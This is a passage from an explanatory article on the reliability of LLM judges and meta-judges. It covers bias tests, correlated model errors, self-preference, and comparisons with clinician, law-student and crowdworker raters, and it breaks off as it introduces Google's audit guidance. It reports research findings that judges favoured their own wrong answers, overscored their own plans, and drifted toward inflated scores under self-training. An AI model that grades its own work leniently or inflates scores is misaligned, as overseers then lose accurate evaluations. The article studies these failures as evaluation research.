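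A judge can also pass one bias test because of another bias. If it always prefers the longer answer, swapping the order of the answers never changes its verdict, so it scores 100 per cent on the position bias test. It fails the verbosity test whenever the added text makes the originally shorter answer longer than the other.

A verdict can change for reasons other than bias. A judge that works out the price of the coat before reading the answers may switch its verdict from 48 pounds to 50. The chain-of-thought test counts this as a failure even though the new verdict is right. Some verdicts would also have changed by chance with the same prompt.

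Ma and colleagues deliberately left out JudgeBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used for their filter. When a judge can't solve a problem, it is hard to tell bias from lack of ability, so leaving out JudgeBench makes the bias results easier to interpret. However, those results can't be combined with Li and colleagues' precision figures, which come from different items and mostly different models.

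### Debate and a judge without position bias

Debate reduced consistency far more than meta-judging did. When R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B served as both judge and critic on MT-Bench, its position consistency fell from 0.772 to 0.696 after one round of debate. Across all of Ma and colleagues' pairings, the first round lowered consistency by an average of 9.4 points for position, 8.4 for verbosity, 4.4 for bandwagon and 11.1 for chain of thought. The second and third rounds changed little.

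How much position consistency the judge lost depended on the critic. With R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B as the judge, position consistency on MT-Bench was 0.754 after a round with Llama-3.3-70B and 0.594 after a round with DeepSeek-V3. The critic's instructions favour disagreement, so some of the loss may come from the judge changing its verdict in response to objections that vary between runs, rather than from a stronger preference for the first answer.

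Ma and colleagues then added a critic that can't have position bias. They made it from Qwen1.5-32B-Chat using PINE, a method that changes how a model processes the order of its input so that swapping the answers makes no difference. After three rounds, GPT-4o-mini's position consistency was 83.1 per cent on MT-Bench and 81.5 per cent on CALM-Alignment, compared with 79.3 per cent on both when it judged alone. Llama-3.3-70B's consistency rose from 81.4 to 82.1 per cent on MT-Bench but fell from 82.3 to 78.8 per cent on CALM-Alignment.

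When Ma and colleagues added the same model to a meta-judge's pool of four, it had almost no effect. Average position consistency rose by 0.8 points in "select" mode and fell by 0.7 points in "conclude" mode. A meta-judge can ignore any verdict in the pool, unlike a debating judge, which has to respond to its critic.

### Whether a meta-judge can detect bias

The meta-judges in "select" mode chose the PINE model's verdict less often than random selection would have, even from a pool of two. Ma and colleagues suggest that meta-judges can't recognise an unbiased verdict and may favour compelling explanations instead.

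This is only indirect evidence about detection, because the meta-judge was prompted for the best judgment, not the least biased one, and a judgment can be free of position bias but poor in other ways. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen1.5 was older than the other models in the pool, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Position bias is especially hard for a meta-judge to detect because a single verdict may show no trace of it. Suppose a judge picks whichever of two answers comes first, but its rationale always discusses their content. A meta-judge that reads one of these verdicts may find it wrong or badly argued, but cannot tell from it that the judge would have decided differently in the other order. Running the judge in both orders reveals the bias with one extra judge call and no meta-judge.

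Verbosity and bandwagon bias can leave more evidence in a judge's rationale. The judge might praise an answer as thorough when the extra text adds nothing, or cite the claim that most people prefer it. But length or popularity can also influence a judge that mentions neither, and then the meta-judge has to assess the answers itself.

The "meta-judge" in *Grounded but Not Immune* diagnoses only verdict changes that the experimenters have already found. Detecting such changes in an ordinary evaluation is harder, because the meta-judge would have to find the affected verdicts itself.

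To test directly whether a meta-judge detects order effects, an experimenter could have the judge assess every pair in both orders and record which verdicts are unstable, meaning that they change with the order. The meta-judge would then see only one verdict for each pair and decide whether order had influenced it. If 19 of 100 verdicts were unstable and the meta-judge flagged 10 of them, along with 16 of the 81 stable ones, it would have found about half of the unstable verdicts, but 16 of its 26 flags would be false alarms. Testing correction as well would require reference labels, since removing the influence of order doesn't guarantee the right verdict.

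### The meta-judge's own biases

A meta-judge has its own preferences, and training can strengthen them. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct compare its own judgments in pairs, then trained it on the winners. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each kind of judgment won.

| Winning judgment | First iteration | Second iteration |
|---|---|---|
| The one that gave the higher score | 63.0 | 97.7 |
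| The one in first place, when scores were equal | 47.8 | 87.8 |
| The one in first place, when scores differed | 41.1 | 56.2 |
| The one in first place, overall | 43.9 | 68.1 |

A meta-judge that chooses the higher score 98 per cent of the time is barely applying the rubric, even if the higher score is sometimes the more accurate one. The judge was trained on the chosen scores, so it learned to give higher scores. Its mean score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two iterations, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. The judge also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions allowed only whole numbers. Wu and colleagues note that these fractions preserved some of the distinctions between answers.

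Comparing each pair of judgments in both orders and weighting wins by position removes the advantage of being first, but it can't recover the information lost to the bias. In the second iteration, the first judgment won 87.8 per cent of comparisons between judgments that gave equal scores. Leaving aside ties and failed outputs, whichever judgment came first must have won in both orders for at least 75 per cent of those pairs. Each judgment in such a pair gets one win of equal weight, so the results cancel out. At most a quarter of the equal-score pairs could therefore show which judgment was better.

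The meta-judge also preferred longer judgments, so Wu and colleagues discarded training pairs in which the winning judgment exceeded a length limit. To counter the judge's preference for long answers, they chose the shortest of the answers scored near the top as the good example and the longest of those scored near the bottom as the bad one. None of these corrections addresses the preference for high scores.

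Position bias persisted, and Wu and colleagues say it prevented further improvement in the third iteration. The third and fourth iterations trained the model to write better answers but not to judge better. The judge's agreement with human rankings improved only at first. On pairs for which GPT-4 had a stable preference, the judge agreed with it 56.0 per cent of the time before training and 57.4 per cent after the fourth iteration.

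The biased meta-judge was still useful for training. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by GPT-4, the final model had a length-adjusted win rate of 39.4 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for the same method without a meta-judge. A training signal only has to be right somewhat more often than not, whereas an evaluation depends on the individual verdicts.

These biases grew because a small model from 2024 was trained repeatedly on its own choices. A fixed meta-judge that reviews an evaluation once has no such feedback loop, unless an evaluator keeps tuning the judge's prompt to produce evaluations that the meta-judge approves.

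### Errors that judge and meta-judge share

A meta-judge with no obvious bias can still miss errors if it tends to be wrong on the same items as the judge. Suppose a judge makes 1,000 two-way decisions and gets 200 wrong. The meta-judge decides each item itself and rejects every verdict that differs from its own. If it is right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the judge's, it catches 160 of the 200 wrong verdicts. If it repeats 60 per cent of the judge's errors, it catches only 80.

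The table compares these checkers when both are right on 800 of the 1,000 items.

| | Independent errors | 60% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected | 160 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Right verdicts rejected | 160 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Verdicts accepted | 680 | 840 |
| Precision of accepted verdicts | 94.1% | 85.7% |

Replacing the judge's verdicts with either checker's would give 80 per cent accuracy, but the independent checker is a much more precise filter. The checker that repeats the judge's errors rejects fewer correct verdicts, so it keeps more items. A model's benchmark accuracy therefore doesn't show how well it will filter a particular judge's verdicts.

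#### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. They used data from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
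| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent figure for Helm measures how often two models' answers match on questions that both got wrong. The repeat rate in the earlier example is instead the chance that the checker is wrong, given that the judge is wrong. For a two-way verdict, Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100 per cent, because two wrong verdicts must be the same.

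Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same base architecture on the HuggingFace leaderboard. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after they controlled for these factors. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

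Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between models. One wrong option may be more tempting than the rest. If an answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer appears to make the same mistake. Questions with wrong keys would make up a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve, which could explain part of the trend among accurate models.

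Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to judging. They subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the resulting differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models' errors are, because any quirk in the human rating affects both models' differences.

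When one model's answers were used to mark the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The test used no judging prompt, so it measures what happens when a judge relies entirely on its own answer. A judge that reads a good explanation might accept an answer that differs from its own.

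#### Similar models and lenient judges

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, did use judging prompts. They measured similarity with a statistic called CAPA, which takes account of how much probability each model gives to every option. It compares the observed agreement, c_obs, with the agreement c_exp expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

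CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.097 / 0.347, or about 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. After the researchers controlled for the answering model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B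 had scored 41 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51 per cent.

In an analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA values, so the trend that Kim and colleagues found also appears with a different measure. The two analyses are not fully independent, because both used the same HuggingFace leaderboard.

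Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the higher marks, they would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Their judges marked answers, not other judges' verdicts, so the size of the effect in meta-judging is unknown.

#### Shared errors among newer judges

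Newer evidence comes from *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), in which six judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored AI agents' plans for using software tools. Possible errors included choosing the wrong tool and using the right tools in the wrong order. A program scored the same plans against known solutions, and alignment measured how close the judges' scores were to the program's.

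On the hardest queries, with no solution in the prompt, the six judges' alignment differed by at most 4.3 points for plans from any one model. Averaging all six gave 79.5 per cent, about the same as the best single judge's 79.8 per cent. Averaging should have helped if their errors had been independent. The judges agreed with one another on 92.6 per cent of scores without a solution and 79.1 per cent with one, but their alignment on hard queries was generally lower without it, so high agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

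Part of the shared error came from the prompt, which made full marks the default score when no solution was provided. When Verma and colleagues lowered the default to half marks, average alignment on hard queries rose by 5.6 points for plans from the weakest model but by no more than 1 point for plans from the three strongest. A judge and a meta-judge given the same misleading instruction can share errors even if their models are very different.

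The program isn't a perfect standard either. A human annotator accepted 92.7 per cent of its scores on a sample of hard queries. In many of the disagreements, the program had penalised a plan for extra details that the annotator considered valid.

None of these experiments measures how often a meta-judge repeats an error in the verdict it reads. The closest figure comes from Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that LLM judges repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors. A meta-judge that repeated those errors at the same rate would catch only 4 per cent of them. However, the LLM judges did not see Jev's verdicts, and less confident errors may be easier to catch.

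### Whether models favour their own work

Many judges prefer their own answers to other models'. The main dispute is whether this is a bias or their own answers really are better. This is hard to settle on subjective tasks such as summarising, because there is no independent measure of quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, studied self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Chen and colleagues call self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful when the reverse is true.

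Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to another model's on mathematics problems that only one of the two had solved, it was right 96.6 per cent of the time. More capable models preferred their own answers more often, largely because those answers were more often right.

But strong models were also more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong. On problems that the other model had solved and Qwen2.5-72B had not, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent of the time on factual questions. These findings are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs, and it prefers that answer in 88 of them. In the other 10 pairs, it prefers its own wrong answer 8 times. Of its 96 choices in its own favour, 92 per cent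 are right, even though it prefers its own answer in 80 per cent of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

The harmful choices don't prove that a model favours an answer because it wrote it. A model that believes the coat costs 48 pounds will probably accept 48 from any source. Isolating self-preference would require comparing the model's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on equivalent wrong answers from other models. Goel and colleagues found that judges are lenient towards similar models, which also suggests that shared beliefs explain part of the effect.

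A meta-judge may accept a wrong verdict because it produced the verdict itself or because it tends to make the same mistakes as the judge. Using a different model as the meta-judge should solve the first problem, but it can solve the second only if that model makes different mistakes. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted nearly all of its own wrong verdicts in three subject areas. That could be bias toward its own output, but a small model may simply be unable to find the errors.

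More reasoning may reduce harmful self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. But the benefit may not extend to other judging errors. When Verma and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in the judge QwQ-32B, its alignment changed by at most 0.3 points.

*AgentJudgeBench* also includes an apparent counterexample to self-preference. GPT-5.4 wrote some of the plans, judged plans, and was one of three "meta-judges" that checked the benchmark's queries. Each query had an easy, a medium and a hard version. The meta-judges checked whether the later versions kept the same solution and whether each was harder than the one before. The table gives the percentage of 198 sets of versions that passed each check.

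| Check | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium version keeps the solution | 100.0 | 94.9 | 100.0 |
| Hard version keeps the solution | 100.0 | 77.8 | 97.5 |
| Medium is harder than easy | 99.5 | 62.1 | 84.8 |
| Hard is harder than medium | 100.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |

GPT-5.4 was the strictest meta-judge on three of the four checks, so its other roles in the project did not make it lenient here. However, the meta-judges reviewed queries, not GPT-5.4's plans or verdicts, so this was a weak test of self-preference. There were also no reference labels to show whether the strictest meta-judge was the most accurate.

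Verma and colleagues found no overall self-preference in GPT-5.4's scores, but the model was too generous about whether its own plans used the tools in the right order. It overscored them on this criterion by 0.172 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 for other models' plans. They found this in a later analysis and can't rule out other explanations. An overall average can hide self-preference on a single criterion, so evaluators who use one model in several roles should check each criterion separately.

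## What human raters add, and where they err

A second model can catch a judge's mistakes, but it seldom adds much knowledge that the first model lacked. Human raters may have knowledge of local conditions or professional practice that the models lack, and they are less likely to share the models' mistakes. Some also have the standing to settle a dispute about values, which no model has. But people have their own biases, and they may be less accurate than a good model on hard technical questions.

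### Clinicians and model judges in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared Rwandan clinicians with five model judges on 524 question-answer pairs. Community health workers wrote the questions to simulate requests for clinical advice. The answers came from other clinicians and from five language models, including GPT-4o. Raters saw 416 pairs in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda.

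The six human evaluators were general practitioners with three to five years' experience. They worked in two groups, each with two raters and a supervisor. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including agreement with medical consensus, likelihood of harm, understanding of local context and potential for demographic bias. They worked alone first, then discussed any scores more than one point apart. Williams and colleagues dropped the 18 pairs on which the raters couldn't resolve their differences.

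The judges were all models from 2025. Each received the rubric, an instruction not to favour long answers, and four examples of human scores. A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was at least 95 per cent likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge or jury | Criteria matched, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 |
| MedGemma | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
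| GPT-OSS | 0 |
| Jury with equal weights | 1 |
| Jury with fitted weights (squared error) | 4 |
| Jury with fitted weights (absolute error) | 5 |

GPT-5 was harsher than the clinicians on eight criteria, and Gemini was more lenient on eight. The best jury matched the clinicians on one more criterion than Claude did alone. But Williams and colleagues chose the jury's weights to fit the clinicians' scores and tested the jury against those same scores, so it would probably do worse on new answers.

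Even four matches may overstate Claude's agreement with clinicians, because the test compares average scores. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would match clinicians whose scores averaged 4, even if it couldn't tell a good answer from a dangerous one. Agreement on individual answers was low, with a mean kappa of 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

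The judges failed most clearly on demographic bias. They gave virtually every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw some potential for bias. A jury can't fix this, because any weighted average of perfect scores is also perfect. Williams and colleagues didn't test a meta-judge, but one that missed the same bias would accept these scores. The judges didn't fail in this way when scoring understanding of local context, so the problem wasn't a general ignorance of Rwanda.

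Better prompts might help, since Williams and colleagues deliberately used a simple one without Rwandan clinical guidelines or information about local diseases. Language mattered less than one might expect. In Kinyarwanda, MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians grew by 0.24 points and Claude's by 0.05, while GPT-OSS moved 0.13 points closer.

Clinicians earned about $9.17 for each answer they rated. Claude, the most expensive judge, cost about $0.12 per answer, or 75 times less. At the clinicians' rate, the 960 labels needed to validate a meta-judge in the earlier cost example would come to about $8,800.

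### Law students and model judges on human rights cases

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 reason from the facts of European Court of Human Rights cases and decide whether a state had violated the right to freedom of expression. The Court analyses such cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with the right and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was proportionate.

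Three senior law students and three recent models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) compared GPT-5.4's reasoning with the Court's. They scored how comprehensive each step was and how concise the whole answer was. The human ratings covered 22 cases. The table uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but can also handle several raters and ordered scores.

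| | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among students (alpha) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among judges (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of each judge with the students' average | 0.16 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.28 |

On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the students did, but each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people. On conciseness, the judges agreed with one another no more than the students did.

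The students' low alpha overstates how much they disagreed. Their comprehensiveness scores were within one point of each other 87 per cent of the time. Because nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, much of that agreement would be expected by chance, and alpha discounts chance agreement.

The same problem weakens the case against the judges. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one student, the average of three has a reliability of about 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. A judge that measured true quality perfectly would then correlate with that average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is more than two-thirds of this maximum, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the judges or the students were closer to the truth.

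Reading the cases closely gives better evidence of what legal expertise adds. In one Turkish case, the Court accepted limits on sending photocopies and printouts to prisoners because prison staff could not reasonably check large numbers of them for hidden messages. GPT-5.4's analysis missed this point. The students gave their lowest scores to the proportionality step, where such considerations belong, but with two of the three prompts the AI judges gave theirs to the step on legitimate aims.

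### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Agreement among raters is good evidence only if they are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. As the previous section described, models often make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each get 80 per cent of two-way verdicts right. Their errors might all be independent, or a shared blind spot might make all three wrong on 15 per cent of items, with their remaining errors independent.

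| | Independent errors | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| All three judges agree | 52% of items | 86% of items |
| Their verdict is right when they agree | 98.5% | 82.5% |

The judges with the blind spot agree much more often, but when they do, they are barely more accurate than a single judge, which is right 80 per cent of the time. If a fourth judge with the same blind spot also agrees, the verdict is still right only about 82 per cent of the time. If the fourth is instead a person who is also right 80 per cent of the time but makes independent errors, a unanimous verdict is right 95 per cent of the time.

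Real human errors are not fully independent of the models' errors, but the Rwandan results suggest that humans and models have different biases. When an answer was longer by one standard deviation, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 1.2 for the clinicians, 2.6 for Claude and 3.4 for Gemini. GPT-5 was no more biased towards length than the clinicians were. The clinicians had a stronger preference for answers from their own group. Their odds of giving a higher score were 2.65 times as great for answers by other clinicians, compared with 1.66 times for Gemini rating answers from its own model family. Neither ratio shows how much of the preference was deserved.

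### How many people should rate an item

Human raters sometimes disagree because some make mistakes when rushed or tired. Each Rwandan rater had to score at least 262 answers on 11 criteria, nearly 2,900 scores in all. Raters also disagree because they read the task differently or hold different values, and in those cases a single rating records only one view.

A majority vote among a few raters doesn't reliably solve this. The table gives the probability that a panel's majority matches the majority of the population it comes from, assuming two labels and randomly chosen raters.

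| Raters per item | Opinion splits 60 to 40 | Opinion splits 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 65% | 97% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% |
| 11 | 75% | over 99.9% |

Three raters are enough when nearly everyone agrees. On a contested item, a second panel of three could easily give the opposite label.

Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research studied how to divide a fixed budget between more items and more raters per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, built a simulator and fitted it to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive posts and tweets about jobs. Each simulated item has a set of probabilities, β, for the labels that people would give it. Human ratings and the outputs of system A follow β. System B's outputs follow

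(1 − ε)β + εϱ,

where ϱ is random noise and ε controls how much of it enters. System A is therefore closer to human opinion by construction, and the question is whether a statistical test detects the difference. Pandita and colleagues tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

Korn and Welty conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. For every dataset in the study, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough with at least one measure of performance, but the smallest sufficient number of ratings almost always came with more than 10 raters per item. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than fewer responses on more items.

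The best balance between items and raters depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. Adding items helps more than adding raters if the goal is only to measure how often a system matches the majority label. More raters are essential for measuring whether the system reflects the range of opinion, because only a large panel can distinguish a 60 to 40 split from a 90 to 10 split with the same majority label.

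These results come from simulations of mostly subjective tasks, so 50 items with 20 raters each may not suit every evaluation. For example, 50 items may miss a rare but serious failure. The simulator also treats ratings of different items as independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) points out that most people rate many items, so one unusually harsh rater can affect a large part of the data.

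The Rwandan study had two raters per answer and the legal study had three, which is too few to show how expert opinion divides. Williams and colleagues used discussion and consensus instead, as committees do when they write clinical guidelines. They didn't record how scores changed during discussion, so the original disagreement can't be recovered.

### When people see the model's answer first

A human rating is a much weaker check if the rater has already seen a model's answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers. The main task was labeling 200 quotes from conversations in New York about vaccines and community health, with five people per quote. One group worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted in the form.

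The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took an average of 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time went on answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions were more confident in their answers and much more likely to choose GPT-4's labels. Of the labels GPT-4 had assigned, the majority of annotators chose 40 per cent without suggestions and 81 to 87 per cent with them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift.

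Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels to score GPT-4. Its average F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels, was 0.47 against the labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against those from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text, although GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases. The findings about the conversations changed too. By majority vote, unaided annotators found 4 quotes in which people said they based their vaccine decision on data, while annotators with text suggestions found 19.

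The task had no answer key, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have corrected the raters' oversights. But labels that GPT-4 has influenced can't be used to test GPT-4 independently. Specialists might also resist suggestions better than crowdworkers.

Research on translation suggests that a model's help can be worthwhile when errors are easier to identify. According to Slator's *Google Translation Evaluation 2025*, a translation trade press article, raters who started from a model's list of translation errors produced better ratings than those who started from scratch. Most raters removed the false errors that researchers had added to the list, but a minority kept about 80 per cent of them. Adding a few false errors is therefore a practical way to find raters who accept whatever they see.

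A person who reviews a judge's verdict and rationale is in much the same position as Schroeder and colleagues' annotators. To get an independent opinion, the evaluator should collect the person's rating before showing them the verdict. The person can then read the rationale and revise the rating, as long as the evaluator keeps both versions.

### What human ratings add to different tasks

#### Checkable facts

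Ordinary human ratings add least when a program or an answer key can check the result. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, argue that crowdworkers are unreliable on difficult mathematics, code and specialist questions. Under time pressure, people may prefer the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. The benchmark therefore uses objective labels.

To build JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept those it answered correctly only some of the time. For each question, they paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, style offers few clues to which is right. GPT-4o then judged each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as errors. In 2024, it judged only 57 per cent of the pairs correctly.

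Newer judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two scores for Kimi-K3 on JudgeBench, 93.5 and 80.5 per cent, which appear to cover only the 154 knowledge questions. GPT-4o scored 51 per cent on those questions. A crowdworker without specialist training is unlikely to do better than Kimi-K3, although confirming this would require a direct comparison.

Objective labels have limits too. An answer key for a multiple-choice question covers only the final choice, so a response that reaches the right choice through bad reasoning still counts as right. Automatic checks can also fail, as when Tan and colleagues' checker marked some right answers wrong because of their formatting. They removed these cases using a second model and manual inspection. People are more useful for inspecting cases like these, and for correcting the key, than for rating every answer.

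#### Expert judgment

Many medical and legal questions have no answer key, but experts can still explain what a good answer needs, so their knowledge can go into the rubric instead of into every rating. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each HealthBench case, such as whether the answer gives the right dose, and judges only had to decide whether the answer met them. GPT-4.1 matched human experts on all 34 criteria that OpenAI assessed.

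Another medical study found high agreement on a well-defined task. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories, using the same framework as the physicians, and agreed with them on 93.1 per cent of answers (kappa 0.852). A broad criterion such as "omission of important information" leaves much more to the judge's interpretation.

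Even a detailed rubric covers only what its writers foresaw, so experts still need to read a sample of answers to find what it leaves out, such as the burden on prison staff in the Turkish case. If the experts disagree, their original scores and reasons are worth keeping, because the disagreement may show that the rubric is unclear or that the question has more than one defensible answer.

#### Contested values and local questions

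Raters sometimes disagree about policy rather than facts or expertise. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of reviewers who disagree about whether a customer service chatbot should offer a refund at once or try to fix the problem first. She argues that the company has to make this decision itself rather than leave it to a majority vote among hired annotators. Hired annotators have no more authority over the company's policy than a meta-judge does.

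Human ratings are still valuable here as evidence of what people think. The evaluator needs enough raters to show how opinions differ, and they should come from the groups the system will affect. A single majority label would hide a minority's objection, even if that minority would bear most of the harm.

The problems raters notice also depend on who they are. An official can tell whether a chatbot has quoted a rule correctly, as Tallam notes, while a citizen can tell whether people can follow its instructions. In Rwanda, the clinicians noticed potential demographic bias that the models missed. Patients from the groups concerned might notice problems that the clinicians missed.

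## Ways to combine meta-judges with human ratings

Human ratings can show how reliable a meta-judge is, settle items the models are unsure about, or correct an average score the models produce. The purpose determines which items people should label.

| Purpose | What people label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | A random sample of all items | Error rates for the judge and meta-judge |
| Escalation | Disputed or low-confidence items, plus a sample of the rest | A more reliable verdict on each item |
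| Statistical correction | A random sample of all items | A more precise average, such as a pass rate |

### Validation

To validate the meta-judge, the evaluator draws a random sample of the judge's verdicts, and people label the same items without seeing either model's decision. Comparing their labels with the models' decisions shows how often the judge is right, what share of its errors the meta-judge catches, and how often the meta-judge flags a correct verdict.

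The sample that people label must include verdicts the meta-judge accepted. Suppose the judge is right on 90 per cent of 300 sampled items, and the meta-judge rejects half of the wrong verdicts and a tenth of the right ones. It then rejects 42 verdicts, 15 of them wrong, and accepts 258, of which another 15 are wrong. People who labelled only the rejected verdicts would find 15 errors, but they couldn't tell whether the meta-judge had caught every error or missed most.

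Because the full sample contains only 30 wrong verdicts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate is wide, from about 32 to 68 per cent. The estimate of the accepted verdicts' precision is tighter, at 94 per cent plus or minus 3 points.

#### A meta-judge at Netflix

A validation result applies only to the kind of item in the sample. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that each apply one pass/fail criterion to short messages telling Netflix members why they might like a title. To tune the judges' rubrics, people labelled examples and wrote a reason for every failure. When a judge and a person both failed a message, a meta-judge compared their reasons. Another model then revised the rubric, using the verdicts the judge got wrong and those it got right for the wrong reason.

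The reasons matter because the system sends them to the model that rewrites rejected messages. On two of the three criteria, tuning with reasons raised the share of bad messages caught more than tuning with labels alone did, though on one of these the judge also rejected more good messages. On the third, the original rubric already left little room for improvement.

Trained raters compared the reasons in 300 pairs, and the meta-judge's decisions matched theirs 98.6 per cent of the time. However, all 300 pairs came from messages that both the judge and a person had failed, so the test didn't cover bad messages that the judge passed. The meta-judge also had a human reason to compare with, which it wouldn't have for an unlabelled item. Kong and colleagues warn that comparing reasons is easier than judging the messages, and that the two models belong to the same family and may make related errors.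 They don't report how many pairs were mismatches. If only five were, a meta-judge that always answered "agreement" would have scored 98.3 per cent.

Their weekly monitoring is broader. At least three raters label each of about 300 messages, drawn in fixed proportions from those that passed at once, those that passed after revision and those that the system dropped. Raters can therefore find bad messages that the judge accepted. The fixed proportions make weeks comparable, but the evaluator has to weight each group's results by its share of all messages to get an overall error rate. Suppose the three groups make up 60, 15 and 25 per cent of all messages, and the judge is wrong on 2, 6 and 30 per cent of them. With 100 messages sampled from each group, the simple average is 12.7 per cent, but the true error rate is 9.6 per cent.

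The system scores the judge and each rater against the raters' majority label, and raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. The allowed gap widens in weeks when difficult items make raters disagree more, and also when one rater is careless. If three raters score 95, 95 and 65 per cent, the judge can fall to about 50 per cent before the system raises an alert.

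A five-week test produced no alerts, but the raters still found problems that the agreement rates didn't reveal, such as messages that met every criterion but were confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's writing experts revise the raters' guidelines and retune the judges to match.

#### Google's audit guidance

In October 2026, Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, summarises for the trade publication IT Brief. It has three parts:

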